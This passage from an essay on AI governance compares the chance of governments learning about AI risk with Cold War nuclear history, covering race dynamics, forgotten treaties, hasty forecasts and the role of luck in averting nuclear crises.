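The desire to win may be the largest obstacle, because better information can strengthen it. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be a reason to pause now. A president who believed the same forecast could decide that the United States had to build one first. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats military adoption as a race, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

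A lead in AI might also do less for safety than the leader expects. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its elaborate security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from this that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the winner of the race would have little time to make its system safe before someone else had one too.

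### Forgetting, wrong lessons and luck

Governments can also abandon what they have learned. President Reagan announced his missile defense initiative in 1983, eleven years after the ABM Treaty, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Participants in the Washington meeting that month thought the world might be entering "unknown territory again" and noticed renewed debate over ideas as basic as deterrence.

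Not all of this was forgetting. Reagan knew the case for mutual vulnerability and disliked its conclusion, much as Kosygin had. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that had ended, and that it kept the United States from defending itself against smaller states. An official who changes his mind because circumstances have changed has learned something in Levy's neutral sense, even if he is wrong. Officials forget when they drop a policy because none of them remembers what it was for. Learning and forgetting can look the same from outside, and a government may do some of both.

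Miller nevertheless describes a broad reversal, in which governments have rejected parts of the Cold War framework and let disputes over compliance undermine others. Relations between the major powers worsened at the same time. Treaties can preserve a lesson after the people who learned it retire, but only while governments want to keep the treaties. Forgetting could be especially harmful with AI. If one American president dropped a predecessor's AI policy and the next president, four years later, had to rediscover the reasons for it, 12 doublings would have passed at the faster rate.

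Learning quickly can make wrong lessons more likely, as with the Americans' hasty pessimism in 1959 about monitoring a test ban. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast in a hurry and warned that it might contain modeling errors. They thought such errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions, but a government could reasonably want a second opinion. In the meantime, thezvi sensibly advises that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails should superintelligence take longer.

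The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that luck, rather than learning or skillful management, prevented nuclear explosions in some crises, and that people who leave luck out of the history become overconfident about controlling the next crisis. Two decisions in 1983 give his argument some support. Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile alarm and Leonard Perroots chose not to match the Soviet alert, and both men had very little information to go on.

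The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence against Pelopidas. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 64 percent chance of getting through 45 years of the Cold War without one. If the annual chance had been 0.1 percent, the figure would have been 96 percent. Survival was more likely than war in both cases, so it does little to show how high the risk was, or whether anything governments learned had reduced it.

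If Pelopidas is right, learning can still matter because it can reduce how often people need to be lucky. A coded lock, for example, prevents a thief from detonating a stolen warhead, so safety doesn't depend on the thief's intentions. But the long delays in learning about nuclear danger would then look tolerable only because nothing went irreversibly wrong during them, and officials who expect to take as long over AI would be relying on similar luck. They might need more luck, because only a few officers had Petrov's job in 1983, while AI companies run large numbers of agents at once, often with nobody watching each one.
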